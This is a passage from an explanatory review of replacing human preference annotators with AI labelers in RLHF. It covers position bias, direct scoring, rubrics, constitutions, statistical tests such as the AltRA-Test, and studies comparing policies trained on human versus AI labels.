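Model size mattered far more than the prompt. On summaries, the large version of PaLM 2 agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the small version 73.8% and the extra-small version 62.7%. The smaller models also showed more position bias, choosing by the order of the responses rather than their content. After the researchers swapped the responses, the large version still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, the small version in 21% and the extra-small version in 56%.

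The direction of the bias also varied with model size. When the models preferred the same position in both orders, the large version chose the first response 94% of the time, while the small and extra-small versions chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another more biased, so running both orders is safer than assuming that a labeler favors the first response.

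Sampling many explanations lowered agreement. In the main experiments, PaLM 2 wrote only its most likely explanation for each order. The researchers then raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more varied, drew 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at the lowest temperature they tried and to 72.8% at the highest. Drawing four explanations instead of 16 made almost no difference. The researchers suspected that higher temperatures produced worse explanations. In one explanation, PaLM 2 praised a summary for mentioning that some kittens had been diagnosed with Giardia, a parasite, although only the other summary named the parasite.

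Sampling may not always be harmful. Bai and colleagues found a small gain from averaging five explanations, using a different model and a test of 438 comparisons that they had written themselves. Developers therefore have to test the method on their own labeler.

### Scoring one response at a time

Lee and colleagues tried direct scoring, without a reward model, because a reward model can become stale. A reward model learns from responses that the policy gave before reinforcement learning, and as the policy changes, its new responses look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from. Developers can periodically collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, but this is slow. In direct scoring, a general language model scores each response as it appears and does not depend on the old responses.

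The prompt asks for a score from 1, which means awful, to 10, which means perfect. The researchers read off the probability P of each of the ten scores, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 and calculated a weighted average:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

They then converted s to a scale from −1 to 1 and used it as the reward. Suppose the labeler gives one response a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The weighted average is 7.1, or about 0.36 on the final scale if the conversion is linear. For another response, the chances are 30%, 60% and 10%, so the average is 6.8, or about 0.29. If the labeler gave only the most likely score, both responses would get a 7 and the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them.

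Policies trained with direct scoring did at least as well as those trained through a reward model. But the labeler has to run on every response during training, which takes a lot of computing power if the labeler is large, so the researchers used the extra-small version of PaLM 2. With a reward model, the labeler labels a fixed set of pairs once, in advance, so the developer can use a larger one. Direct scoring also avoids the labeler's bias towards the first or second response, since it scores one response at a time, but it relies on the labeler using the ten-point scale consistently.

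### Rubrics and models that judge themselves

Many developers now give the labeler a rubric, a written list of criteria, and have it check each criterion separately. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer, but make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

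reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w_K × s_K

Here s₁ is the response's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and K is the number of criteria. Suppose a user asks for a letter of condolence of under 150 words. The rubric might give 0.5 for naming the person who died, 0.3 for offering specific help and 0.2 for keeping to the limit. A letter that names the person and is short enough, but offers no help, scores 0.7. Unlike the single number from a reward model, this score can be broken down to show which criteria the letter met. But a cold letter could still get full marks, because the rubric does not mention warmth.

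A constitution differs from a rubric mainly in scope. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a set of criteria for all prompts, while a rubric can apply to a single prompt. Developers can use rubric scores directly as rewards, or compare the scores of two responses to produce a preference label.

With rubrics, people can do their work before training starts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts, each with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria curated by experts, or about 3,000 criteria in all. The researchers trained a small model on 80% of the prompts, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Their settings imply that the judge assessed about 12,800 responses during training, at a total cost of about $12. No person had to read those responses to produce the rewards. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third,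 then declined with further training on the same rubrics.

Language models can also write the criteria. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) gives a model a piece of knowledge, a problem, a reference answer and several candidate answers, and asks it for one to five criteria. Each criterion needs a description, a weight and, where possible, a model answer. In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one model at Alibaba both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for judging the answers. The training rewards rubrics for distinguishing between responses and agreeing with other rubrics for the same prompt, among other things. On five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, the 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 3.09 points higher than the best comparable method. However, agreement among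 rubrics from the same model is weaker evidence than agreement among people, because the rubrics can all miss the same thing.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses a similar arrangement in a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer trains conventional reward models. It uses simple rules and test cases to check tasks with clear answers. For other tasks, it prepares training data with rubrics and uses a generative reward model, a language model that can reason about a response before judging it. The model being trained, called the policy, also serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. Any tendency to favor its own kind of answer is therefore a particular concern.

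DeepSeek still uses human labeling. The company writes that the approach needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which could still be a large number for a model of this size. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the annotators compare responses, score them or check rubrics.

### Human labels as examples for AI labelers

Other developers still produce pairwise labels, using both people and language models for the same dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs at Skywork AI and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labeled a "gold" set and language models labeled a larger "silver" set. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and used no human annotators.

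In the first stage, the software looked up pairs in the gold set that were similar to each new pair and included them, with their human labels, as examples in the AI labelers' prompt. Lee and colleagues had used the same examples for every pair, which may be one reason their examples helped so little. The Skywork team compared versions of its method and concluded that both human annotation and this use of human labels to guide the models were important.

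Skywork also sampled several answers from each of several models, then combined them within and across models. The mixture is meant to reduce the bias of any single model, which sampling from PaLM 2 alone could not do. The software randomized the order of the two responses. Over a large dataset, this keeps either position from having a systematic advantage, but a single label can still depend on the order unless the labeler sees both orders.

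The team chose comparisons over scores, although it noted that scores had proved more effective elsewhere. Scoring would have required people and models to share a standard for what each score meant, which the researchers considered impractical. Two labelers who use a ten-point scale differently can still agree on which of two responses is better.

Language models drafted a guideline for each pair, describing the qualities a user would want, and human annotators checked and corrected the drafts in the gold set. The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could ask chatbots for help but had to make the decision themselves. NVIDIA, by contrast, had barred its annotators from using language models at all. Liu and colleagues still count their labels as human annotation because a person makes the final judgment, so a "human" label in a recent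 dataset may include a good deal of AI work.

### Claude's constitution and the people behind it

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with constitutional methods since 2023. In an early account, it wrote that the model had received no human data on harmlessness. The constitution was then a list of separate principles. In January 2026, the company replaced the list with a long document that explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways, in the hope that Claude will apply those reasons sensibly in new situations.

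Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Such rankings contain preference labels, so a model can still be making the comparisons that annotators used to make. Anthropic also trains Claude on texts based on the constitution and on examples of good responses. In one set of experiments, it found that examples alone were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective.

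People decide most of what goes into the constitution, with some help from models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, alongside five named people and many other contributors. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. Writing a constitution is influential work, but it employs far fewer people than labeling hundreds of thousands of pairs.

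The constitution has not replaced Anthropic's crowd workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describe the workers' tasks in almost the same words. Both also say that training aimed to align the model's behavior with the constitution. These descriptions of crowd work cover the company's models in general, so they do not show whether people and Claude judged the same kinds of response.

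## Testing whether a model can stand in for an annotator

Even a perfect AI labeler would sometimes disagree with human annotators, because people make mistakes. A short calculation shows how far its agreement rate can be from its accuracy.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, which nobody can look up, and that each person finds it with probability p. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

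agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree on 75% of pairs, p is about 0.85. (The equation has another solution, 0.15, but that would mean people are usually wrong.) Now let q be the probability that an AI labeler finds the right answer:

agreement between labeler and person = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If this agreement is 78%, q is about 0.90. The labeler disagrees with a person on 22% of pairs but is wrong on only 10%, so it is more accurate than the person, who is wrong on 15%. Even a labeler that was always right would agree with a person only 85% of the time.

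The estimate depends heavily on how often people agree with each other. This table keeps the labeler's agreement with a person at 78% and varies the human figure:

| Agreement between two people | Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 83% | 92% |
| 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 78% | 87% | 87% |
| 85% | 92% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 81% |

Under these assumptions, the labeler is more accurate than a person only if it agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. Developers therefore have to measure both agreement rates on the same pairs.

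Lee and colleagues compared PaLM 2's 78% agreement with human annotators on summaries to a human figure of 73% to 77%, but the two figures were measured differently. The 78% covers only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, giving a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. The human range comes from one subset of Stiennon and colleagues' data and describes how often labelers agreed with researchers and researchers agreed with each other.

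Lee and colleagues don't report how often people agree with each other on the high-confidence pairs alone, so PaLM 2's 78% is not enough to show whether it could replace a human annotator. If two people would agree on 85% of those pairs, for example, PaLM 2 was less accurate than a person. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Lee and colleagues did not filter by confidence, but they again don't report human agreement on the same pairs.

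The calculation also assumes that people and the labeler make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that everyone, including the labeler, picks a fluent but false answer on 10% of pairs. The same agreement rates of 75% and 78% would then mean that people are right only 75% of the time and the labeler about 80%, not 90%. If only the people pick the false answers, a labeler that is always right agrees with a person on just 75% of pairs, the same rate as between two people. Agreement rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

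Many preference comparisons have no right answer. If people disagree because their tastes differ, q = 0.90 means only that a labeler agrees with the majority on 90% of pairs.

Raw agreement also counts matches that occur by chance. *Reliability without Validity* compared 21 AI judges from nine providers on three standard benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. Raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The paper also found severe position bias in judges that gave consistent answers to repeated questions, so consistency doesn't replace checking against people.

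### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. A developer has at least three people label the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and has the model label it too. The test then runs as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana.
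2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as Ana.
3. Count the items on which the model matched the others at least as well as Ana did, and the items on which Ana matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share of items is significantly greater than Ana's share minus a tolerance, ε.
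5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the model matches the other annotators better than Ana does on 20, Ana matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 62. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 82% and Ana's is 80%. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model's share has to be significantly above 70%, which is 10 points below Ana's. It is 12 points above that limit, or about 1.9 standard errors. A model exactly at the limit would do that well about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but the result could still fail after the correction for multiple tests.

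The tolerance reflects the higher cost and effort of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass even if it does somewhat worse than the people it replaces. A developer who needs expert quality may want a lower tolerance.

The researchers tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which annotators compared chatbot responses in pairs. With the basic prompt, no model beat any of MT-Bench's three experts, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time.

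These failures do not show that the models judged badly. Each expert labeled only about 82 items, and each item had about two labels, so leaving out one expert usually left a single label for comparison. The experts agreed on just 66% of items. When the remaining annotators are inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether the model or the excluded person matches them better, so the test rarely passes the model. Calderon and colleagues consider such failures useful because they can alert researchers to vague guidelines or unsuitable annotators.

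Researchers also use the test outside preference labeling. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026), a study of how language models represent concepts, uses it to check GPT-5-mini's labels against those of graduate students.

The test works only if the same people label many of the same items. Crowd workers often stop after a few items, and many published datasets do not record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the test's requirements.

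The Statistical Turing Test, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, also needs a shared group of at least four annotators. Researchers calculate the annotators' agreement, then recalculate it with the model replacing each annotator in turn. The model passes if the average agreement after replacement is neither much higher nor much lower than the original. A model that raises agreement too much fails because it is distinguishable from a person. This rule suits studies of how people's opinions vary, but a buyer of preference labels would not usually reject a model for being more consistent than the annotators.

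The permitted difference depends on the gap in agreement between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a factor. The test's designers recommend no value for this factor, so two researchers with the same data could choose different values and reach different conclusions.

### Replacing one label in three

Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for datasets in which different people labeled different items. It needs at least three human labels per item but does not need to know who gave them. In its standard form, the procedure is:

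1. Draw items at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some items will appear more than once.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three, also chosen at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels and for the mixed ones, and subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha.
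5. Add the tolerated loss to the difference.
6. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of the repeats.

Repeated drawing, known as bootstrapping, shows how much the result might vary with a different sample. The tolerated loss depends on how much people disagree:

tolerated loss = c × (k_c ÷ k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here k is the number of labels per item in each calculation, and k_c is three, the number of labels per item for which the researchers calibrated c. The recommended value of c is 0.1. With three labels, the middle fraction, k_c/k, is 1, so the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. With ten labels the fraction is 0.3, because replacing one label in ten affects agreement less than replacing one in three.

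The researchers chose c using simulated labels, for which they knew the right answers. With 200 items and c = 0.1, the test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better models. For two-way choices, it accepted only 82% of the better models, even with 200 items. A developer testing A-or-B preference labels should therefore plan on more than 200 pairs, or over 600 human labels.

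### Two models on MultiPref

MultiPref, the dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of chatbot responses, shows how the calculation works. Omar and colleagues used a five-step scale that included the strength of each preference. Human alpha was 0.28, so the tolerated loss is 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.072. These are the results for two models that reasoned before choosing:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
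|---|---|---|
| Human alpha | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mixed alpha | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Difference | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Difference plus tolerated loss | +0.122 | +0.032 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passes the test because replacing a random human label with Gemini's made the labels more consistent. By this measure, Gemini was a better choice than another annotator from the same pool.

GPT-5.6 Terra probably fails on MultiPref. Its loss of 0.04 is within the limit, but the remaining margin has to stay above zero in about 95% of the repeats. On another dataset with the same number of items, Terra's best prompt left an average margin of about 0.07, but the 5th percentile was only 0.01. A similar spread on MultiPref would take the margin below zero. The published totals also suggest that Terra fails. With its best prompts, it passed on eight of the 17 datasets it labeled, and on at least eight datasets other than MultiPref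 it either lowered agreement less or raised it. Those datasets probably account for all eight passes.

A mixed alpha understates the difference between a model and a person, because only some of the labels have changed. Three labels form three pairs, and the model's label is in two of them. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, this gives:

mixed alpha = ⅓ × human alpha + ⅔ × alpha between model and person

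The alpha between model and person works out at about 0.36 for Gemini and 0.22 for Terra, compared with 0.28 between two people. The lowest mixed alpha within the limit, 0.208, corresponds to an alpha between model and person of only about 0.17. Allowing the group's disagreement to rise by 10% therefore allows the model to disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with each other.

The test compares Gemini with a typical member of the annotator pool, which in MultiPref is half crowd workers and half experts, so passing it does not show that Gemini could replace the experts. To test that, a developer would need at least three expert labels per pair, and MultiPref has two.

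### Results from 2026

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Some models couldn't handle every type of material, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. Under the default setting, in which models reasoned before answering, they passed in 71 combinations, or 35%. Counting each model's best prompt instead raised this to 95, or 47%.

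The figure of 95 is somewhat inflated, because each model had up to five attempts on the same items and each attempt was another chance to pass by luck. A developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, had 83 passes.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the prompt. Every model passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews for which people inferred the star rating. None passed on four other datasets, which covered loneliness, hate speech, persuasive arguments and image captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on the remaining 16 datasets with at least one prompt. Gemma-3-12B, a small model that anyone can download, passed on eight of 17, as many as GPT-5.6 Terra.

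In 49 of the 71 default passes, the model's label raised agreement. In 12, it lowered agreement, but not by enough to fail. In four other combinations, the mixed labels matched or exceeded human agreement, but the model failed because the results were too uncertain. A developer who looked only at average agreement would have wrongly accepted the model in those four.

For models that passed with 300 items, the researchers also looked for the smallest number that would have been enough. The median of the models' averages was 111 items, and all but one average fell between 70 and 150. This confirms that a modest sample can be enough for a model that does well. It is weaker evidence about borderline models, because the researchers left out models that failed with 300 items.

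CIFAR-10H, a dataset of pictures with known answers, provides a way to check the test. People identified the object correctly 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for tasks with right answers, but preference labels rarely have right answers to check against.

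The choice of test can also change the verdict. Omar and colleagues compared the AltRA-Test with the older Alternative Annotator Test in 94 cases where both could run, and the results matched in 68. The two tests gave similar numbers of passes, 44 and 42, but differed widely on some datasets. On one about irony, the AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the older test none, while on one about conversation safety, the AltRA-Test accepted four and the older test nine. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, so a developer should choose the test before seeing the results.

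### When people barely agree

Human agreement was low in most of the datasets that asked people which of two AI outputs they preferred:

| Dataset | What people compared | Human alpha | Tolerated loss | Mixed alpha with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Chatbot responses | 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.33 |
| T2I-DPO | Images | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.14 |
| Vibe-Arena | Web pages | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.13 |
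| T2V-Preference | Videos | 0.04 | 0.096 | 0.08 |
| TTS-Preference | Synthetic voices | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.02 |

Gemini passed on all five with at least one prompt, but the last two passes mean very little because the test tolerates a larger loss of agreement when the human annotators agree less. For the synthetic voices, the mixed alpha could fall to −0.089, which is worse than chance, and still be within the limit.

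A model that chose at random could pass under these conditions. Its label would agree with people only by chance, so the mixed alpha would fall to about a third of the human alpha. The loss would be about 0.19 on MultiPref, more than the 0.072 allowed, but about 0.03 on the videos, within the limit of 0.096.

Simulations had similar results. A random model never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when human alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that level, a developer should first try to get more consistent human labels, for example by clarifying the instructions. If annotators still disagree, passing the test mainly shows that the model's labels are about as uninformative as theirs.

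When people disagree, the Alternative Annotator Test tends to fail models, while the AltRA-Test tends to pass them. These results may therefore reflect low human agreement more than the quality of the model.

### Minority views and shared mistakes

Both tests reward a model for matching the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that when annotators choose between fixed options, the ideal labeler under their test always gives the annotators' most common answer. If 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, a model that always chooses the short answer should do well, even though it never reflects the minority's preference.

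Omar and colleagues simulated this with ten annotators split into two groups with different views. When one group was much larger, models that followed it usually passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely did, even when they represented its views more accurately than its own members. A model that judges carefully can therefore fail the test because it reflects the smaller group's views.

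A developer can find such problems by running the test separately for each group. The researchers did this with DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of conversations with a chatbot. Four models passed with all the annotators pooled. When the researchers tested 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups.

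All these failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on each model makes a chance failure more likely. They justify collecting more labels from the groups concerned but don't prove that the models misjudge what those people want. The method also requires at least three labels per item from each group, which few preference datasets have.

A developer who lacks information about groups can use a stricter version of the AltRA-Test that also fails models that raise agreement too much. This version needs far more data. In simulations, models exactly as accurate as the human annotators passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

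Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. If annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality and the model does too, its labels will match theirs and it will look reliable. The same happens if some annotators secretly submit a chatbot's choices and the developer then tests a similar chatbot.

Omar and colleagues simulated a shared bias by giving each item a tempting wrong answer, which annotators chose in about half of their mistakes. When models had the same bias, the AltRA-Test still accepted only 2% of those that made more mistakes than the annotators. However, a developer could not have told from a passing result that the model and the annotators were making the same mistakes.

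When only the people had the bias, the AltRA-Test accepted 91% of the better models, down from 98% without any bias. In this case, a more accurate model scores lower because it doesn't repeat the annotators' mistakes. The Alternative Annotator Test was more vulnerable, accepting 18% of the worse models. To find such errors, a developer needs evidence other than the annotators' labels, like checked facts or pairs designed to expose a particular bias.

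The AltRA-Test replaces one label in three, while a developer who switches completely to AI labels replaces them all. Different annotators' quirks partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a single model can repeat the same quirk in every label, and a reward model can learn it. The test also treats each AI label as a firm choice, so a pass does not show that the probabilities behind soft labels are reliable.

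## Comparing the models trained on human and on AI labels

Developers buy preference labels to train a model, so the most direct way to compare two sources of labels is to train a policy on each and ask people which policy gives better responses. Lee and colleagues did this for three tasks at Google. Much of the argument for AI labels still relies on their results. For example, an April 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, cites them as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback.

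### Two policies from the same baseline

For each task, the researchers started both policies from the same supervised baseline, an extra-small version of PaLM 2. The AI labels came from the large version of PaLM 2. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning setup for both policies, with 95% of the weight on the reward and 5% on the penalty for drifting from the baseline.

For the final evaluation, three human raters assessed each of about 2,000 items, which consisted of one prompt and responses from several policies. For summaries and helpfulness, the raters ranked the responses without ties. The researchers converted these rankings into win rates, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one policy's response to another's. For harmlessness, the raters marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe. Agreement between the raters was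 reasonable, at 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This table shows the win rates, with and without a correction for the length of the responses:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

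Raters judged 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline.

For summaries and helpfulness, the uncorrected differences between policies trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels were not statistically significant, but this does not prove the policies were equally good. The 2,000 items were spread over all three tasks and several side experiments. If one comparison used 500 items, its margin of error would be about ±4 points, and a real gap of two or three points could go undetected. Results also varied between evaluations, with the same AI labeling method scoring 71% against the baseline in the main comparison and 67% in another.

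The 12-point gap on harmlessness is statistically significant, but the paper does not explain it. Noisy human labels may be part of the reason, since the reward model trained on them was less accurate on this task than on the other two. The harmless rate also does not measure helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. The result shows that AI labels produced a safer policy, but not whether that policy was a better assistant.

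### How much of the gain came from length

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length.

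Correcting for length removed more than half of the gain on summaries. The lead over an even split fell from 21 points to 9 for the policy trained on AI labels, and from 23 to 11 for the one trained on human labels. Both lost 12 points, so the comparison between them hardly changed. The correction may be too severe, since some of the preference for longer summaries may be legitimate. It made little difference for helpfulness and slightly widened the gap on harmlessness, to 91% against 78%.

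The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after the length correction, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on the baseline. The main results therefore cover three tasks where preference training was already known to work.

When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed differences that the win rates did not show. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the post's author had not given. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended a summary with "How do I get over this?" when the post's author had not asked that. In a blind test on 70 examples, however, people's rankings of the two policies for accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly.

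### Why a less accurate reward model can train an equally good policy

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices than those trained on human labels. For summarization, they picked the summary that the annotator preferred in 74.2% of held-out comparisons, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on human labels. The corresponding figures were 67.8% and 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% and 72.1% for harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with the AI-label reward models were about as good as those trained with the human-label ones at summarization and helpfulness, and were safer on the harmlessness task.

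Random errors in the held-out labels do not explain this gap. Suppose that each human label matches the majority preference 84% of the time, which fits an agreement rate of about 73% between two people. The two reward models for summaries would then match the majority 86% and 93% of the time, by the formula used earlier to estimate a labeler's accuracy, so the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

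A more likely reason is that the test favored the reward model trained on human labels. The held-out comparisons came from the same collection as its training labels, so it could learn those annotators' habits. If they unusually liked a certain phrase, for example, learning that preference would raise the reward model's accuracy on the test without leading to summaries that Google's raters preferred.

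Reinforcement learning also uses a reward model differently than a preference test does. The test uses a fixed set of response pairs, many of them written by different models. During training, the reward model has to score new responses from a single policy, which may differ from each other in ways that the test pairs did not. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a discrepancy between reward models' performance on preference tests and in reinforcement learning.

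Lee and colleagues' side experiments on summaries show how loose the connection can be:

| Source of labels | Labeler's agreement with people | Accuracy of the reward model | Policy's win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 79.3% | 73% |
| Large PaLM 2, short instructions | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| Large PaLM 2, detailed instructions and reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% (67% in a second evaluation) |
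| Extra-small PaLM 2, detailed instructions and reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |

The short instructions produced a more accurate reward model than the detailed ones but a worse policy. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained with detailed instructions 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. The labeler's agreement with people correctly predicted which policy would be better, but the researchers caution that two policies are too few for a general rule.

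Although the extra-small labeler had low agreement with people, the policy trained on its labels had a win rate of 68%, not significantly below the 71% for the large labeler's policy. The labeler's errors may have done little harm to the policy because so many of them came from position bias. Averaging the labels from the two orders makes those errors uninformative instead of misleading.

### When the labeler is stronger than the model that wrote the examples

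In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the apparent gain from AI feedback comes from comparison with a weak baseline. In many open projects, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers for the first stage of training, while the stronger GPT-4 gave the preference labels for the second.

The researchers tested this with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They trained several open models to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used the other 90% for preference training with labels from GPT-4 or Claude. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For most of the open models, preference training raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating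 GPT-3.5 alone.

The advantage disappeared when the stronger model also wrote the examples. Open models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did at least as well as models that first imitated GPT-3.5's answers and then had preference training. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the labels, preference training added little or nothing. The results with Claude were similar.

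A toy calculation in the paper suggests why. The researchers imagined 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher usually gives answers around the 80th percentile and a weak student around the 40th. Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers it is given, and hardly any of the student's are very good. Preference training on those answers therefore improves the student but leaves it well below a student that imitates the teacher.

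These experiments show that a gain over the baseline may depend more on the example answers than on the labels. They do not show that people would have been better labelers, because they included no policy trained on human labels. The judge was also the same model that gave the labels.

Both of Google's policies started from the same baseline, so the comparison between human and AI labels still holds. The size of their gain over that baseline is harder to interpret. The summarization baseline had learned from Reddit users' summaries, and raters preferred the trained policies' summaries to these about 80% of the time. Training a policy to imitate summaries by the large PaLM 2 might have achieved much of the same gain without any preference labels, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

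However, a stronger labeler cannot fully explain the improvement, because the extra-small labeler was the same size as the policy and still produced a large one. For helpfulness, the researchers had the baseline model score the policy's responses directly, and the resulting policy beat that baseline 66% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human labels. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and a hurried annotator may write a short answer but prefer a detailed one when comparing. A language model can need more computation to compare two long answers than to write one. A developer with access to a strong AI labeler should therefore test whether training on its answers works as well as training on its preferences.

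### An experiment in which human labels did better

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator of human feedback so that researchers could develop training methods without paying annotators. To check it, they collected real preference labels from crowd workers for responses to 10,000 instructions. They then trained versions of LLaMA 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on human or simulated labels. Crowd workers compared the results with responses from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on 805 instructions:

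| Training | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| Labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| Supervised baseline | 44% |
| Simulated labels with added noise | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators almost as often (65% of the time) as they agreed with each other (66%). A similar agreement rate therefore does not guarantee that a labeler's data will train an equally good policy.

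The five-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap is roughly two standard errors of the difference. The researchers also used the same small group of screened crowd workers for the training labels and the final judgments, so the policy trained on human labels could have learned its judges' preferences. These workers preferred longer responses, and the win rates are not corrected for length. In Google's study, the human labels came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators, so the policy trained on them did not have this advantage.

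The noisy labels did badly because the researchers designed them to be inconsistent. They combined 13 simulated annotators, with different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. This made the simulator useful for its main purpose, comparing training methods. Its rankings of the methods were almost the same as those from real people, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers had trained themselves. But training a finished model on the simulator's labels worked no better than skipping preference training.

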